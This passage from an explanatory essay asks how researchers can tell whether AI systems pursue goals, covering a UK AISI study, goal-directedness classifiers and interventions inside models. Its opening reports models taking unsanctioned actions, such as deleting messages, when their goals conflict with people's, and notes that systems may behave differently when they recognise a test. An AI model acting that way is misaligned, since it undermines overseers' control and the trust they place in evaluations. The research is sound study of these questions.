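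Strategic and non-strategic features each explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, though the strategic share ranged from 30% to 70% for most models. The strategic features with the largest effects were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that people's aims differed from its own. According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, depending on how capable the models were. That would raise a 10% rate to about 14%. The most influential non-strategic features were telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of and telling it whether to act independently or consult people.

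More capable models were not more strategic overall, but there was some evidence that they were more sensitive to conflicts between their aims and people's. This varied a lot between models.

The experiment is strong because the features varied independently, so a model that had misread a scenario would be unlikely to respond to them in the pattern expected of a model with goals. UK AISI concludes that earlier examples of such behaviour were partly signs of genuine misalignment. But the even split does not measure how goal-driven the models are, since the institute acknowledges that a different choice of features could have produced a different split. It also accepts that a conflict might make models delete messages more often just by drawing attention to the possibility. Stories about machines in conflict with people could have the same effect. The results are therefore good evidence that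 the models respond to incentives, but weaker evidence that they have goals of their own. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Changing the situation and looking inside

Cherep and colleagues want researchers to study AI agents as biologists and psychologists study animals, by systematically changing an agent's surroundings and watching how its actions change. They describe a robotics study in which Raffin and colleagues compared walking controllers that had learned from experience with simple oscillators that repeat the same movements without using sensors. The two were competitive on standard benchmarks, but when the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse while the oscillators kept working.

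The noise showed which system was responding to its surroundings, but the system that ignored them coped better. Success under changed conditions is therefore not by itself a sign of agency. A different change, such as tilting the floor or moving the destination, might well have favoured the controller that uses its sensors, so an experimenter has to work out what each explanation predicts before making a change.

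Repeating a test in new settings helps because each new setting multiplies the number of answers that Block's table would need, and can reveal which of several models of the world a system like the medical AI is using. Repetition works best when the settings differ in ways that matter to the explanations under test, so an experimenter would learn little about a language model from a hundred rewordings of one story.

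If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test anyone can run, only evidence from inside the system can decide between them. Researchers have used internal evidence to show that a network playing Sokoban follows the plans it represents, and they have decoded a rough map from the language model tested in mazes. Internal evidence can also save time when a behavioural test is possible but would take years.

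Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train classifiers that detect goal-directedness. They compared policies that are nearly optimal for some randomly chosen reward with policies chosen entirely at random, and defined the goal-directedness of a policy as

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen to suit a reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{chosen at random})}.$$

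If the two kinds of policy are equally common and a classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy was chosen to suit a reward, then $G = 0.8/0.2 = 4$. In small artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and could reach more states. This pattern makes sense on average, but a guard whose goal is to stay at its post would get a low score despite having a goal.

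Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a language model, Llama-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one token in each answer. The researchers expected this sparse feedback to resemble a distant goal. A classifier learned to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, then correctly ranked new copies, trained on different problems, by how sparse their feedback had been. This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the copies with sparse feedback pursued any goal. Xu and Rivera call their evidence preliminary.

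*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, recommends interventions that would distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them. If a negotiator has a stored target of 10% off, changing that number to 20% should make it aim for 20%. Nobody could find such a number in Block's table, and giving the table a new target would mean rewriting a vast number of replies. The difference is useful, but a thermostat would also pass this test, because its dial stores a temperature and its switch keeps the room close to it.

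Internal interventions can even separate the three explanations of the cleaning robot. Suppose an engineer finds the robot's rewards in its memory and adds 2 to the low-battery reward for cleaning. The maximiser now cleans when the battery is low, while the other two still dock. If she undoes this change and adds 2 to the low-battery reward for docking, only the minimiser cleans. The robot without preferences docks in both cases.

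But she had to know which numbers were the rewards. As Rajcic and Søgaard argue, anyone looking for a goal inside a system must already have an idea of what would count as one. This is easy for the robot, because an engineer designed it with rewards. In a trained network, a number that changes behaviour might represent a goal, a belief about what is possible, or a habit. Researchers can make further changes to test which it is, but they need a theory of how goals differ from beliefs and habits to know what result to expect in each case.

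Block imagines an extreme case in which a computer calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and uses the results to make a robot behave exactly as that person would. An inspector would find positions and velocities in the computer's memory, but nothing labelled as a goal. Block thinks the computer is not intelligent, because it is only calculating paths. Someone else could argue that the simulation contains the person's goals at a higher level of description. An inspector who examined a human brain particle by particle would not find a goal either, so failing to find one at that level proves little about the computer.
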